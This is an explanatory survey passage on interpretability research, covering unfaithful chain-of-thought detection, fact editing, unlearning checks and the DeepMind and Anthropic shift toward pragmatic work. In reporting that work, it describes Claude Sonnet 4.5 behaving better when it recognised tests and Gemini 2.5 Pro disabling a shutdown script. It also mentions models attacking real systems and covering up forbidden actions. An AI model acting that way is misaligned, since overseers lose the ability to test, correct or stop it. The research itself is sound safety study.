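Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the written steps may not match what the model did, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of adding 36 and 59. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, try to detect such mismatches automatically. Their method has four steps:

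1. In each sentence of the reasoning, discard tokens that the model was almost certain to write. Replace each remaining token with an alternative, let the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measure how much the sentence's meaning and the model's next predictions change. Keep the few tokens that matter most.
2. Build a small attribution graph for the sentence, tracing back from the last of these tokens to the others.
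3. Compress each graph into a vector with a second neural network. Make another vector for the same sentence by averaging the model's activity over its tokens at one middle layer.
4. Connect the sentences into two larger graphs, one from each set of vectors, and measure the distance between them. A large distance suggests that the reasoning is unfaithful.

In both of the larger graphs, the connection from sentence i to a later sentence j has the strength

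A(i, j) = [1 if j comes directly after i, otherwise 0] + λ · max(0, cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)),

before a rescaling that makes the connections out of each sentence add up to 1. Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the sentences' vectors, cos measures how similar they are, and λ sets how much similarity counts. Suppose the averaged activity makes sentence 4 look closely related to sentence 1, but their circuits have little in common. The connection will be strong in one graph and weak in the other, which increases the distance.

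The method traces only selected tokens, because tracing every token in a long piece of reasoning would take too much computation. Shen and colleagues report better results than earlier detectors on four datasets. Those detectors mostly judge the text alone, for instance by asking another language model whether the reasoning is plausible, so they can miss reasoning that is plausible but unfaithful.

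This method uses circuits more than explanations. Nobody labels the features or reads the graphs, and the output is a single score, so users can't learn from it what the model did instead of the steps it wrote. The "external" vectors come from the model's activity while it processes the sentences, not from the words themselves, which makes the comparison less direct than it sounds. The human labels used to judge success rest on visible signs of unfaithfulness, because there is no record of the model's true reasoning to check against. Good scores on these datasets therefore show that circuits add a useful signal, but not that the method would catch a mismatch with no visible sign.

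### Finding a fact and editing it

An influential method for editing facts rested on the intuitive idea that a fact should be changed where the network stores it. Researchers used causal tracing, a form of activation patching with random noise, to locate facts in MLP blocks in the middle layers, then rewrote the weights of one of those blocks.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this connection fact by fact. If tracing locates a fact in layer 5, editing layer 5 should work best for that fact. They found essentially no such relation. The best layers to edit were much the same for every fact, and knowing the tracing result added almost nothing to predicting whether an edit would succeed. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. For one of these kinds, tracing results were related to success, but the choice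 of layer was still a far better predictor.

An edit can write a stronger, competing signal at any point that later layers read, without removing the old fact from where it was stored. Tracing may therefore correctly show where the information normally passes and still be a bad guide to where an override will work. The result also concerns only one way of locating facts, which uses random noise. Swapping in values from another prompt can give different results.

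Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) gave a partial reply in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They separated the components that look up a fact from those that only pass it on to the output, and edited only the first group. When the researchers rephrased the question or tried to retrain the model to recover the fact, these edits held up better than edits placed by the usual localisation methods. Knowing where to edit can apparently help, provided that researchers have worked out what the components there do.

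More recent work on neurons suggests why editing a single place is fragile. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. These neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a person could still read how the model recalled it, even though the mechanism was evidently hard to edit.

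The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), applies this approach to models trained to forget hazardous knowledge, such as techniques for cyberattacks. Developers check the result of such training by asking the model questions about the knowledge, but a model could score low whether the knowledge was removed or only hidden. By comparing neurons before and after training, Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide it. The comparison helps distinguish the two cases, though it doesn't supply a better way to remove the knowledge.

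Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether adjusting it will steer the model's behaviour. Researchers who want to change behaviour may therefore do better to look at these connections than at where the feature is.

### Whether to aim for complete explanations

These uses all rely on partial explanations, and this has influenced what two large laboratories choose to work on. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why the company's interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Neel Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Bilal Chughtai, who led the studies of modular addition, automated circuit discovery and group multiplication, were among those who wrote it. The team now picks problems that matter for whether artificial general intelligence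 (AI that can do most things people can) turns out well, and measures progress on "proxy tasks". In one such task, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it.

The team cites several obstacles to explaining models completely. Superposition may extend across layers, self-repair makes the results of interventions harder to interpret, and sparse autoencoders leave errors that do not appear to be going away. Models also increasingly rely on long reasoning and tool use, which makes the algorithm to be explained much longer. The team saw no sign that models built to be interpretable, such as weight-sparse transformers, would become cheap enough to replace the leading models.

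The post reviews the team's own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. For months the researchers measured how accurately the features reproduced a model's activity, but in hindsight they could not say how much a given improvement mattered. They learned more from practical tests. They had expected classifiers built on a few features to handle unfamiliar data better, but these classifiers mostly did not. Features were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signals for whether a model has information about a person.

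Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. The model had scored 0 per cent on tests for misaligned behaviour because it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from its activity, its rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. This direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and learned features did no better. The post acknowledges that some of the new behaviour in such experiments may be a side effect of the intervention.

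In another case, Google DeepMind's researchers wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied, and they saw no need to look inside the model.

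The team calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several. It doesn't claim that such work is useless or should stop, but thinks an additional researcher would usually do more good elsewhere. It also accepts that undirected research might produce the largest breakthroughs, and says its members disagree about how much of it to do.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later, with more emphasis on urgent need. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had aimed to fully understand how networks work by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

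One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes the method that worked for Gemini's shutdown problem less reliable and gives researchers more reason to look at activations. Another reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to each incident.

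A reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects to how the pragmatic approach judges research. It argues that if interpretability has to beat methods that ignore a model's internals, the research that survives will be whatever scored well, whether or not it produced understanding. The argument is about incentives, and the post cites no experiment. Pragmatists answer that a proxy task can itself test understanding, as the search for a hidden goal does.

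The equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers are still attempting the larger project, according to *Reverse engineering*, a page in a 2025 survey of AI safety research. Nick Cammarata makes the most optimistic case for it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He helped to write *Zoom In*, the paper that presented the neuron for cat faces and car fronts, and now thinks that he and his co-authors misread their evidence. He attributes the messy neurons in InceptionV1 mostly to flaws in its architecture and to weak tools. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

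Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, an earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. Many neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs turn out to have developed them from a single job. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". If this is right, researchers could study the network directly, without sparse autoencoders, which would remove one of Google DeepMind's obstacles.

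Cammarata calls these audits preliminary and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Goodfire, where Cammarata works, also has a commercial stake in the idea. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it. But Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, reached a compatible result, finding that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

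Understanding individual neurons would not be enough to understand the algorithm they carry out. Even the neuron circuit for subject–verb agreement had about 100,000 connections, and someone would still have to explain what they do together. Self-repair and long chains of tool use would also remain obstacles.

The second part of Shone and Dunlap's work provides the kind of evidence the pragmatists ask for, with mixed results. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped auditors find hidden behaviours in retrained models. Their advantage is that they need no labels or extra training, which matters most when nobody yet knows what to look for.

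testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a short reply to Goodfire by a pseudonymous writer, asks which texts the company used to reach its conclusions. Safety researchers mainly want to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and neurons that are easy to read on ordinary text may be less so elsewhere. The reply proposes repeating the analysis on gibberish, on attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests a baseline that would suit most of the work on circuits, which is whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt.
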